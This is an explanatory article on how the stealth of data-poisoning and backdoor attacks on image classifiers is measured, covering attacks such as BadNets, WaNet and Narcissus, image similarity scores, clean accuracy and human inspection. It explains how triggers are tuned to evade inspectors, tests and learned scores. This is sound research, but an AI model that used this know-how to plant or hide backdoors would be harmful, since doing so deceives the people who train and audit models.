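# How the stealth of data poisoning attacks is measured: image similarity, clean accuracy and human judgement

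## Poisoned data, backdoors and who might notice them

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters the data a machine learning model is trained on, so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chooses. The usual target in this literature is an image classifier, which learns from a large set of pictures with labels such as "stop sign" or "bird". Most organisations don't collect all these pictures themselves. They download public datasets, scrape the web, buy from vendors or use a model someone else has trained, and each of these gives an outsider a chance to tamper with the data or the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacks by purpose: some lower a model's overall accuracy, some cause errors on particular inputs, and some plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains the attacker's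 signal.

A backdoor is useful to the attacker only while nobody finds it, and papers that propose one usually claim that it is stealthy. They support the claim with measures of how closely the poisoned images resemble the originals, the model's accuracy on ordinary data, and sometimes tests on people. The strength of this evidence depends on who is looking, what they are looking at, and what they can compare it with.

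### A patch and a wrong label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a classifier of American road signs. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures in the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the original and altered pictures together. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels, whether or not the labels are correct, and a yellow square that always comes with the same label is an easy pattern to fit.

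The finished network classified clean signs about as well as one trained only on clean data, with an average accuracy of 89.3 per cent against 90.0. But it misclassified 90.3 per cent of stop signs bearing a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the square was present.

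The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern or change to an input that sets off the backdoor. Three numbers describe such an attack, and the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives their usual definitions. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy, which the survey and many other papers call benign accuracy, is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) measures ASR only on test images that do not already belong to the target class *t*, so the rate is Pr[*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t*], where *T* adds the trigger to image *x*, *y* is the true label and *f* is the model. Without that condition, a correct answer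 on a target-class image would count as a success for the attacker.

Papers calculate poisoning rates from different totals, so the rates need care to compare. Turner and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, and reported the poisoned share of a single class. Their 6 per cent is 300 images, or 0.6 per cent of the whole training set. A lower rate leaves fewer altered images to find, so Li and colleagues treat a low poisoning rate as part of stealth, alongside a small change to each image.

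The stop-sign attack is dirty-label, meaning that a person can see that the poisoned pictures are labelled wrongly. In a clean-label attack the labels look correct. Pasting the trigger only onto pictures that already belong to the target class keeps the labels correct, but it hardly works. Turner and colleagues explain that the model can classify a picture of a bird by the bird, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, a rate of 0.05 per cent. The patch attack reached an ASR of 88.12 per cent with wrong labels and 2.60 per cent with correct ones. Clean-label attacks compensate for this loss by changing the image in other ways, which a person might also notice.

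### Three occasions for noticing

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, sort technical defences by whether they act on the training data, on the finished model, or on inputs that arrive once the model is in use. The same division works for people, who have very different things to inspect at each stage.

A data inspector examines the training set before training. An inspector who owns the original dataset may still have a clean copy to compare with each suspect image. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of whether people detect manipulated images, treats such owners as the strongest human defenders. Participants in this role looked at pairs of images and answered whether the two were identical. Weaker defenders have no original and can judge only whether an image looks normal. One questionnaire for them showed three clean images as a reference, then 20 different images from the same dataset. Someone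 who has scraped images from the web may lack even the reference images and have only each image, its label and a general idea of what the labelled object, such as a bird, looks like.

When a poisoned image has the wrong label, a person can spot it without seeing the original. Turner and colleagues used a dirty-label attack to poison 100 of 50,000 training images, then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank all 50,000 by how badly the label fitted the picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, roughly thirty times their share of the whole set. When the researchers looked through the top of the list, they found pictures with plainly false labels. Human inspection probably has to start with a filter like this, since Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to check every sample in datasets as large as today's. Even then, people may not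 look at the images it flags.

A model tester has the finished model and a set of clean, labelled images not used in training. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer who has outsourced the training accepts the model if its accuracy on those images reaches a threshold. The threshold may come from experience, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from the contract. None of the test images contains the trigger, so a backdoored model passes if it is accurate enough on ordinary images. A tester with access to the model's weights can also use Neural Cleanse, one of the defences that Nguyen and Tran describe. It searches for a small patch that would make the model assign any input to a given class, and an unusually small patch raises suspicion.

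The last chance to notice the attack comes when the attacker presents a triggered input to the working system. An onlooker, such as a guard beside a face-recognition gate, sees one scene, with no original to compare it with, no label and little time. Zeng and colleagues argue that inputs at this stage get less review than training data, because they arrive online and the system must often respond at once. They therefore magnify their trigger threefold in use, from a maximum change of 16 out of 255 in any pixel value in the poisoned training images to a maximum of 48. Turner and colleagues likewise trained with a faint trigger and tested with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint version had succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, the visible version succeeded nearly always. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, say that being able to apply the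 trigger matters more than hiding it at the moment of attack. For these attacks, a similarity score computed on the training images does not measure what an onlooker would see.

Not every attack gives all these people a chance to notice it. Li and colleagues distinguish users who adopt someone else's dataset, users who send their data to an outside platform for training, and users who adopt a finished model. The victim has the poisoned images and can examine them only in the first case. WaNet assumes the third, in which the attacker controls all of the training and delivers the model, so Nguyen and Tran set aside defences on training data. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) also gives the attacker full control of data and training. If the customer never receives the training images, their near-perfect appearance deceives nobody, and the trigger's invisibility can matter only to someone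 who sees a triggered input when the model is in use.

### Where the human inspector came from

The requirement that people not notice a trigger goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked face recognition, and imagined an insider on a company's data-collection team who slips a few dozen images into the training set. They listed a trigger that is "hard to notice even by human beings" among the attacker's goals, for two reasons. People who examine the data are less likely to remove the poisoned samples, and other attackers, who do not know the trigger, cannot exploit it.

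Li and colleagues credit this paper with the first discussion of invisibility, but they state its requirement more strongly, saying that the poisoned image should be "indistinguishable compared with its benign version". Their wording implies an inspector who also has the original, and a pattern that is hard to notice in the poisoned image alone can be easy to spot when the two are side by side. The stronger wording also suits similarity scores, which cannot be computed without the original.

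Chen and colleagues measured the ASR, accuracy on clean test data, and the success rate of a wrong trigger. They did not measure visibility in either sense, but pointed to sample pictures instead. When they mixed triggers into a face at 20 per cent strength, they could clearly see a Hello Kitty cartoon as a watermark, but a pattern of random noise was still hard to notice.

They also gave every poisoned face the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, whoever the face belonged to. An inspector could therefore spot the wrong labels by comparing names with faces, even without noticing the faint patterns. Turner and colleagues addressed this weakness. They called an attack label-consistent if all its poisoned samples appear correctly labelled to a human. The term clean-label, already used for attacks on particular test inputs, expresses the same idea. Their method slightly distorts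 images of the target class so that they are harder to classify by their content and the model learns to rely on the trigger. Stronger distortion made the attack more effective but the labels less plausible, so they set a limit and reported that all the images they inspected at that limit still matched their labels. They did this inspection themselves, knowing how the images had been altered.

### The attacks that recur

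A handful of attacks turn up again and again in studies of stealth, either as the proposal or as the comparison:

- **BadNets**, the attack of Gu and colleagues, pastes a small opaque patch onto the image.
- **Blend**, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture or a noise pattern faintly over the whole image.
- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly, with the same warp in training and in use.
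- **BppAttack**, from Wang and colleagues, reduces the number of colour levels, by default to 32 per channel, and scatters the rounding errors among neighbouring pixels to hide visible bands.
- **Hidden Trigger**, from Saha and colleagues, uses correctly labelled training images that contain no visible trigger but resemble triggered images in the model's internal features; the patch itself appears only in use.
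- **Narcissus**, from Zeng and colleagues, adds to correctly labelled images a faint pattern optimised to look, to a model, like a strong example of the target class.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows three attacks on the same traffic sign. BadNets adds a square in the corner, Blend overlays a cartoon cat, and WaNet applies a distortion that the caption calls imperceptible to humans. In their standard form, all three change the labels, as does BppAttack. Li and colleagues point out that even if the trigger is invisible, a picture poisoned this way does not match its label. Hidden Trigger and Narcissus avoid this mismatch. But Hidden Trigger works in fewer settings, since it relies on a victim who adapts an existing model. According to *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a later attack in the same line, Hidden Trigger is not effective on models trained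 from scratch.

Papers on such attacks usually claim that the poisoned images look the same as clean ones and that the model works as well as before. Chen and colleagues counted both properties as stealth. Wang and colleagues put only the first under "imperceptible" and listed clean accuracy under "effective", together with the attack success rate (ASR). A data inspector or an onlooker might notice a visible change in the images, with or without the originals for comparison. Model testers might notice a drop in accuracy, which they can check by running the model on thousands of clean images without ever seeing a poisoned one.

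## Scores that compare a poisoned image with its original

The usual evidence that poisoned images look unchanged is a similarity score, computed by comparing each original with its poisoned version. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) applied ten such scores to ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They intend the scores for benchmarking and auditing, not for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the poisoned data.

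### Changes to pixels

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 255. Subtracting the original from the poisoned image leaves a list of *N* differences, δ₁ to δ_N. The simplest scores, called norms, condense this list into one number:

- ℓ₀ counts the differences that are not zero.
- ℓ₁ = Σ|δᵢ| adds up their sizes.
- ℓ₂ = √(Σδᵢ²) squares them first, so a few large changes weigh more than many small ones.
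- ℓ∞ = max|δᵢ| is the largest single change.

The mean squared error is the average squared difference, MSE = (1/*N*) Σδᵢ², or ℓ₂² divided by *N*. Attack papers usually convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, write as

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the highest possible pixel value, here 255. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller error. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB, and halving every pixel change adds about 6.

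These scores can rank the same two altered images differently. Suppose one copy of a grey image has every pixel changed by 8 levels, and another has only a 4×4 patch changed, by 128 levels (half the full range).

| Score | Every pixel changed by 8 | 4×4 patch changed by 128 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ (32×32 image) | 1,024 | 16 |
| ℓ₁ (32×32 image) | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| ℓ₂ (32×32 image) | 256 | 512 |
| ℓ∞ (any size) | 8 | 128 |
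| PSNR, 32×32 image | 30.07 dB | 24.05 dB |
| PSNR, 64×64 image | 30.07 dB | 30.07 dB |
| PSNR, 224×224 image | 30.07 dB | 40.95 dB |

On the small image, the patch does better by ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and worse by ℓ₂, ℓ∞ and PSNR. As the image grows, the two alterations tie on PSNR at 64×64, and beyond that size the patch scores better. The patch always contributes the same total squared error, but the MSE divides it by the number of pixels, and a 224×224 image has 49 times as many as a 32×32 one. When a screen shows both images at the same width, the patch looks a seventh as wide in the larger image, but anyone who zooms in sees the same block with the same contrast.

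The effect appears in measurements of DFBA, an attack that edits a trained model directly, without any training data, and uses a patch of fixed size as its trigger. Tajalli and colleagues measured its PSNR at 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels), 31.3 on Tiny-ImageNet (64×64) and 33.1 on Imagenette, which they scaled to 80×80. The measured gains over CIFAR-10 are 6.0 and 7.8 dB, and the formula predicts 6.0 and 8.0 from the change in size alone. BadNets stayed near 26 dB on all the datasets because its total pixel change grew with the image. For a small local trigger, a PSNR from one dataset is therefore of little use for comparing the attack with another measured at a different resolution.

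### Structure and learned features

PSNR also ignores how the changes are arranged. Adding 8 to every pixel makes a picture slightly brighter, while adding 8 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 8 from the rest covers it in fine grain. Both changes give a PSNR of 30.07 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) distinguishes these cases. It compares the two images through a small window:

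SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + *C*₁)(2σ₁₂ + *C*₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *C*₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *C*₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the original and the poisoned image within the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the two vary together. The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The first factor in the numerator and denominator compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The final score is the average of the results over the whole image, and identical images score 1.

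With the usual constants for 8-bit images, brightening a mid-grey area with a standard deviation of 20 levels, such as foliage, by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998, while the grain gives 0.93. In a smoother area, such as a clear sky with a standard deviation of 5, the same grain gives 0.63. SSIM therefore falls more when noise is added to a plain background, where it is also easier to see. A small patch affects only the windows that overlap it. All the others score 1, so the average stays high.

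Both scores compare pixels at matching positions, which is a drawback when an attack moves the content of an image. A slight warp shifts edges, so pixels beside an edge can change a great deal while the picture still looks the same. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the images through a neural network instead. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, set out how it works. The program feeds both images to a network, typically AlexNet, that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. At each layer *j* and each position in the image, the network produces a list of activations *o*ⱼ, one for each channel, and a channel may respond to an edge, a texture or part of an object. The distance is

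LPIPS(*x*, *x*′) = Σⱼ (1/(*H*ⱼ*W*ⱼ)) Σ ‖*w*ⱼ ⊙ (*o*ⱼ(*x*) − *o*ⱼ(*x*′))‖²

where the inner sum runs over all positions in a layer of height *H*ⱼ and width *W*ⱼ. The symbol ⊙ means that each channel's difference is multiplied by its own weight from *w*ⱼ. Identical images have a distance of 0.

The LPIPS weights are fitted to human choices. Zhang's group collected a dataset, BAPPS, in which people saw a reference image and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the reference. A small additional network predicts these choices from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. The distortions include conventional ones, the output of neural networks, and errors from sharpening, colouring or enlarging pictures. In tests by Ghazanfari and colleagues, LPIPS scored between 61 and 84 per cent for agreement with human choices, depending on the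 type of distortion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

LPIPS's weights were fitted to the judgments of people who saw the original and chose which of two versions was closer to it. A data inspector with no original has a different task, which is to decide whether anything is wrong with a single image. LPIPS also averages over positions, so a small patch has a limited effect on it, as it does on SSIM.

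### Different scores, different rankings

Tajalli and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of score matters. The table lists five of their ten attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Trigger | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | opaque patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 25.8 | 0.0044 |
| DFBA | patch | 13.5 | 2.99 | 25.3 | 0.0017 |
| BppAttack | fewer colour levels | 24.6 | 0.525 | 40.5 | 0.0002 |
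| WaNet | slight warp | 46.5 | 1.42 | 31.5 | 0.0043 |
| Blend | faint overlay | 230 | 4.92 | 21.0 | 0.0483 |

BadNets has the most obvious trigger in the literature but the smallest ℓ₁ of the five. Its PSNR is almost 6 dB lower than WaNet's, while their LPIPS scores are practically equal. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, BadNets' patch has a better LPIPS score than WaNet's warp (0.0054 against 0.0067; lower is better). DFBA's patch changes some pixels by 84 per cent of the full range, yet it scores better than WaNet on both LPIPS and SSIM (0.992 against 0.978 for SSIM). This happens because the scores are averaged over the image, so a drastic change to a few pixels can count the same as a tiny change to all of them.

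Tajalli and colleagues also used a less common score, the spectral angle mapper. It treats each pixel's colour as a vector and measures the angle between the original and poisoned versions, so it ignores changes in brightness. On Imagenette, BppAttack does better than BadNets on PSNR, by more than 14 dB, but worse on spectral angle, which is about twenty times as large (0.029 against 0.0014).

Agreement between scores is limited evidence that an attack is hard to see. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the image scores had an average rank correlation of 0.69 within each dataset, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation is automatic, because PSNR is a rescaled MSE. SSIM and LPIPS also often agreed strongly, but both can give a conspicuous patch a good score, as they did with DFBA. The main outlier was ℓ∞, which depends on the single largest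 change and so penalises patches heavily.

Reported values of the same score can also differ widely for the same attack. Yin and colleagues reported a PSNR of 20.1 dB for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, while Tajalli and colleagues reported 40.5 dB, a difference of about a hundredfold in MSE. If pixel values are evenly spread, rounding them to BppAttack's default of 32 levels gives a PSNR of about 40.6 dB, and rounding to four levels gives about 20 dB. The two groups therefore probably used different settings or scaled the pixels differently. The discrepancy matters because Yin and colleagues' own attack scored 35.7 dB, which is better than their figure for BppAttack but worse than Tajalli and colleagues' figure.

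Scores for WaNet also vary between papers. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues report 30.0 dB, close to Tajalli and colleagues' 31.5 dB, but their SSIM is only 0.77, compared with Tajalli and colleagues' 0.98. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives WaNet 14.2 dB, barely above the 14.1 dB of a visible patch. It reports 35.9 dB for its own attack, a lead of almost 22 dB over WaNet, but the lead would be about 4 dB with Tajalli and colleagues' figure. Baseline scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the strength of each trigger and the code that computed the scores.

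### Training images and triggered inputs

Attacks that use a stronger trigger at test time than in training have two sets of scores. Narcissus triples every pixel change at test time, which multiplies the MSE by nine and should lower PSNR by 9.5 dB. Tajalli and colleagues measured nearly that drop on CIFAR-10, from 24.2 dB for the poisoned training images to 14.9 dB for triggered test images. SSIM fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

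There was a similar gap for Adap-Patch, an attack designed to keep poisoned images close to clean ones in the model's internal features. Its training images scored 28.7 dB and its triggered inputs 18.2 dB. For Adap-Blend, a related attack that uses an overlay instead of patches, the scores were 26.4 and 20.9 dB.

A paper can make an attack look stealthier by choosing which images to measure. Adap-Patch's PSNR is about 3 dB higher than BadNets' on training images but more than 7 dB lower on triggered inputs. Reporting SSIM instead can hide this gap, since Adap-Patch's SSIM falls only from 0.972 on training images to 0.956 on triggered inputs. A single PSNR therefore cannot support a claim that the trigger would be missed both by someone inspecting the training data and by someone seeing the triggered input. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that papers state which images they measured, along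 with the trigger setting and the resolution.

### Scores that need no original

Other scores come closer to judging an image as someone who had never seen the original would. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences with shared code, combined SSIM with several of these scores.

One is BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator), which rates a single image by how far its local brightness statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Lower scores mean better quality. The paper also uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to rate each image for quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. Each rating compares the image with opposite descriptions, such as a good photo and a bad photo.

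The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. A neural network turns every image into a list of features, and the program summarises each set by its average μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means the two sets have similar features overall, but it cannot show whether any particular image looks odd. Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned images with clean images of the target class. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images show objects from other classes, such as dogs labelled as aeroplanes, so part of the distance would remain even if the trigger changed nothing.

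They found only small differences in quality between poisoned and clean images for most attacks, and concluded that most attacks are stealthy. They discuss two exceptions, Input-Aware and LF. Input-Aware generates its triggers with a network that places no limit on how visible they are, and they are often easy to see. The LF trigger contains only low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image. Its FID was high because nothing in the attack limits how far the poisoned image departs from the original. Yet Wu and colleagues class the LF trigger as invisible and the BadNets trigger as visible.

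Small differences in quality ratings show that an attack did not degrade the images much, but they are weaker evidence that nobody would spot the trigger. A crisp yellow square on a crisp photograph of a stop sign need not lower the picture's quality, and many unpoisoned photographs are blurred or noisy.

### Optimising an attack against its own score

Many newer attacks compute the trigger by optimisation. Some include a similarity score in the quantity they optimise, and the papers presenting these attacks then report the same score as evidence of stealth.

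*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that generates a separate faint trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. The optimisation adds a penalty of max(0, *p* − PSNR), which applies only while the PSNR is below a chosen threshold *p*. The penalty does not favour a PSNR above the threshold, and a stronger trigger works better, so the PSNR settles close to *p*. With *p* set to 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 dB, the resulting PSNRs were 26.4, 28.7, 30.0, 32.4 and 34.1 dB. These figures mostly show that the optimisation worked. Lin and colleagues took their range of thresholds from the values reported for earlier invisible attacks, and chose 30 dB as the default.

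Scores that are not part of the penalty are more informative. The baseline was Univ, an earlier attack on all classes at once. Its visible triggers had a PSNR of 19.3 dB.

| Attack and threshold | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, 26 dB | 26.4 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, 28 dB | 28.7 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, 30 dB | 30.0 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, 34 dB | 34.1 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

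Lin and colleagues report that at a threshold of 26 or 28 dB, IU beats Univ by at least 7 dB of PSNR but does worse on SSIM and LPIPS. At 30 dB and above, it does better on all three. Judged by PSNR alone, IU would have looked clearly better at 26 and 28 dB too.

The more similarity scores an attack optimises, the harder it is to find independent evidence of its stealth. Zhang and colleagues attack models that learn from unlabelled images, and their optimisation lowers LPIPS while raising PSNR and SSIM. They report all three, including an SSIM of 0.963 and an LPIPS of 0.0090 on CIFAR-10, and describe the noise as hardly detectable. They also report two scores that they did not optimise directly. Their FID of 16.3 was the lowest in their comparison, and their feature similarity index (FSIM), which compares edges and other prominent features, was the highest at 0.969. These two scores are stronger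 evidence, although the optimisation also reduces another distance between sets of image features, which may well have helped lower the FID.

An image with a PSNR of 34 dB has a small average error even if the attacker optimised for that score. But the score may then be a poor guide to how the image looks, because the optimisation can exploit any difference between the score and visual appearance. Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising against it, so they recommend a varied set of measures instead of one standard score.

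### Fooling a learned score

Scores that rely on neural networks also share the networks' weaknesses. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for small changes to photographs that would most alter the network features LPIPS compares. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels, and they describe such changes as nearly imperceptible. Almost all the images they tested then scored above 0.5 on LPIPS, a level at which earlier researchers considered differences visible to people.

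This experiment made LPIPS too high, whereas an attacker would want it too low, so it does not prove that someone could deliberately give a visible trigger a low LPIPS. But the low LPIPS of BadNets and DFBA shows that an obvious patch can score well even when nobody has tried to lower its score. The error that Ghazanfari and colleagues demonstrated could make attacks such as Narcissus seem less stealthy than they look, because an optimised pattern might raise LPIPS more than its appearance warrants.

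In another test, the researchers changed the distorted images in BAPPS by at most 8 levels per pixel value, and LPIPS's agreement with the human choices fell by up to 15 percentage points. They then retrained its weights on images altered in this way to produce R-LPIPS. For distortions made by neural networks, R-LPIPS agreed with people almost as often as LPIPS did on unaltered images (83.0 per cent against 83.5), and more often when one of the two distorted images was attacked (75.2 per cent against 70.0). Retraining reduced the weakness, but the attack still lowered R-LPIPS's agreement by about eight points.

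Scores that need no original carry an additional risk because the scorer itself may contain a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*, Yu, Xia and colleagues poisoned the training data of models that predict how people would rate a picture. An attacker can then raise or lower the predicted rating by adjusting the strength of a faint trigger. The model rated one photograph 67.5, close to the human rating of 68.7. With the trigger added, the predicted rating fell to 30.0 in one version and rose to 105.7 in another, although both versions had a PSNR of about 36 dB. The attack requires poisoning the scorer's training data, so it threatens people who train a scorer on ratings from an untrusted source more than those who use a well-established one.

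### Comparing versions of one attack

Image scores are still worth using because they take very little computation, give the same result whenever the images and code are the same, and can cover every image in a dataset. Tajalli and colleagues point out that the scores depend mostly on the trigger and hardly on the victim model, so the team did not recompute them for each type of network. Having people judge ten attacks on four datasets would take far more time, and the results would vary with the participants.

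Scores are also most dependable when only the strength of a trigger changes. In Lin and colleagues' tests, each increase in the PSNR threshold from 26 to 34 dB made the same kind of pattern fainter and also improved SSIM and LPIPS. Their graph of PSNR against attack success rate (ASR) shows how much a weaker trigger reduces attack success. The ASR fell as PSNR rose, but was still high at 28 dB.

This argument doesn't extend to comparisons between a patch, a warp and a layer of noise. Their ranking depends on the score, the resolution and the stage of the attack, and a lead of several decibels may reflect the shape of the trigger more than its visibility. Only tests with human viewers can show whether a given score predicts what people notice.

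## Accuracy on clean data

Researchers count unchanged accuracy on clean data as stealth because a customer who tests the finished model, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, finds nothing wrong. The customer would reject the model if the backdoor pushed its accuracy below their threshold.

Gu and colleagues contrast backdoors with an earlier attack on models that many users train together. That attack poisoned 10 per cent of the training data and made the model misclassify one class 99 per cent of the time, which a test on clean images would probably reveal. Their own experiment used 90 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, one for each way of mistaking one digit for another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network, and in some cases 0.05 points below it.

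They concluded that testing on clean images is not enough to detect the attack. Later papers present the same kind of result as a strength of the attack. Nguyen and Tran, for example, write that WaNet achieves "invisibility without sacrificing accuracy".

### Why accuracy is easy to keep

Clean test images contain no trigger, so a backdoor can lower clean accuracy only through side effects, for example if the poisoned images disturb what the model learns about ordinary ones. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues ensured that clean images didn't contain the trigger by placing it in a corner that was dark in all of them.

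These side effects are usually small when the attacker alters few images. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, 150 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, and the network still learns the ordinary task from the other 49,850. Even if all 150 have wrong labels, the network can easily tell them apart by the trigger, so it can fit them without changing how it classifies the rest. Gu and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement as two networks side by side, one for the ordinary task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that selects between their outputs. A real attacker has to fit both into one network, but the neurons that responded only to the yellow square suggest that training can produce a similar separation.

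In the digit experiments, the error on clean images rose with the share of poisoned images in the training data. Strengthening a backdoor after training can also reduce clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American road-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. It classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for an unpoisoned counterpart, so a customer choosing by clean accuracy would have taken the backdoored network. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 61.6 per cent. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1 per cent, but also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3 per cent. With a factor of 100, accuracy was 30.8 per cent on triggered signs and 59.4 per cent on clean ones.

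### How small a loss a test can reveal

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test uses *n* randomly chosen images, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

An accuracy of 94.7 per cent measured on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models with independent errors is √2 times as large, about 0.32 points. A difference must be roughly twice that, a little over 0.6 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a customer with only 1,000 test images, the standard error for a single model is 0.71 points. Even if this customer knew exactly how accurate a clean model would be, a loss of 1.3 points would be less than two standard errors.

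The clean and backdoored models usually classify the same test images and share many mistakes, so treating their errors as independent overstates the uncertainty. If only the clean model is right on *b* of the *n* images and only the backdoored model is right on *c*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. With *n* = 10,000, *b* = 210 and *c* = 190, the difference and its standard error are both 0.2 points. Independent errors would produce about 1,000 disagreements instead of 400, which gives the standard error of 0.32 points above. A tester who has both models' answers to every image can therefore detect smaller losses than a reader who has only the two overall accuracies.

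Two clean models trained in the same way will not have exactly the same accuracy, because each network starts from random weights and sees the images in random order. Tajalli and colleagues trained each of their models once, then retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more random seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices. For BadNets, Blend and BppAttack, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) varied by less than 0.5 points, but WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent. A loss of 0.2 points between one clean and one poisoned model is therefore too small to attribute to the poisoning. Measuring a loss of that size would require training several models of each kind and comparing the averages.

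### Losses in a single class

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. If a backdoor makes the model misclassify 30 more cats, accuracy on cats falls by 3 points but total accuracy falls by only 0.3, which is less than one standard error of the difference. The loss is easier to detect in the accuracy on cats alone, where it is three standard errors, because at 94.7 per cent accuracy the standard error of a difference between two models is 1.0 point for one class. But checking every class raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 40 per cent, if the ten comparisons are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

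An average can hide such a loss, as it did in the road-sign experiment, where speed-limit signs were the target class. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 87.1 per cent. With the yellow square, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points and the average by only 0.7, partly because accuracy on warning signs rose by 2.3 points.

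Small changes in the error rate for a single class mean little. In one digit experiment, the error rate on clean images of the digit 4 doubled from 0.20 to 0.40 per cent, but that was only about two more mistakes in roughly a thousand images. The error rate on the digit 7 fell by about the same amount.

A tester also needs a clean baseline for each class, because some classes are harder to classify than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, report clean test accuracies of 82.66 per cent for cats and 85.73 per cent for dogs in CIFAR-10. Someone who knew only a model's overall accuracy might mistake figures this low for damage from poisoning.

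### The choice of baseline

Tajalli and colleagues tested ten attacks on ResNet18 networks and compared the attacked models with clean ones. The table gives the clean accuracy, in per cent, for six of the attacks. The poisoning rate was 5 per cent, except for DFBA, which poisons no data.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
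| BadNets | 94.5 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| Blend | 94.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 88.6 |
| BppAttack | 94.4 | 73.0 | 59.4 | 88.9 |
| WaNet | 93.4 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 86.6 |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9 | 70.9 | 57.0 | 87.6 |
| DFBA | 94.3 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

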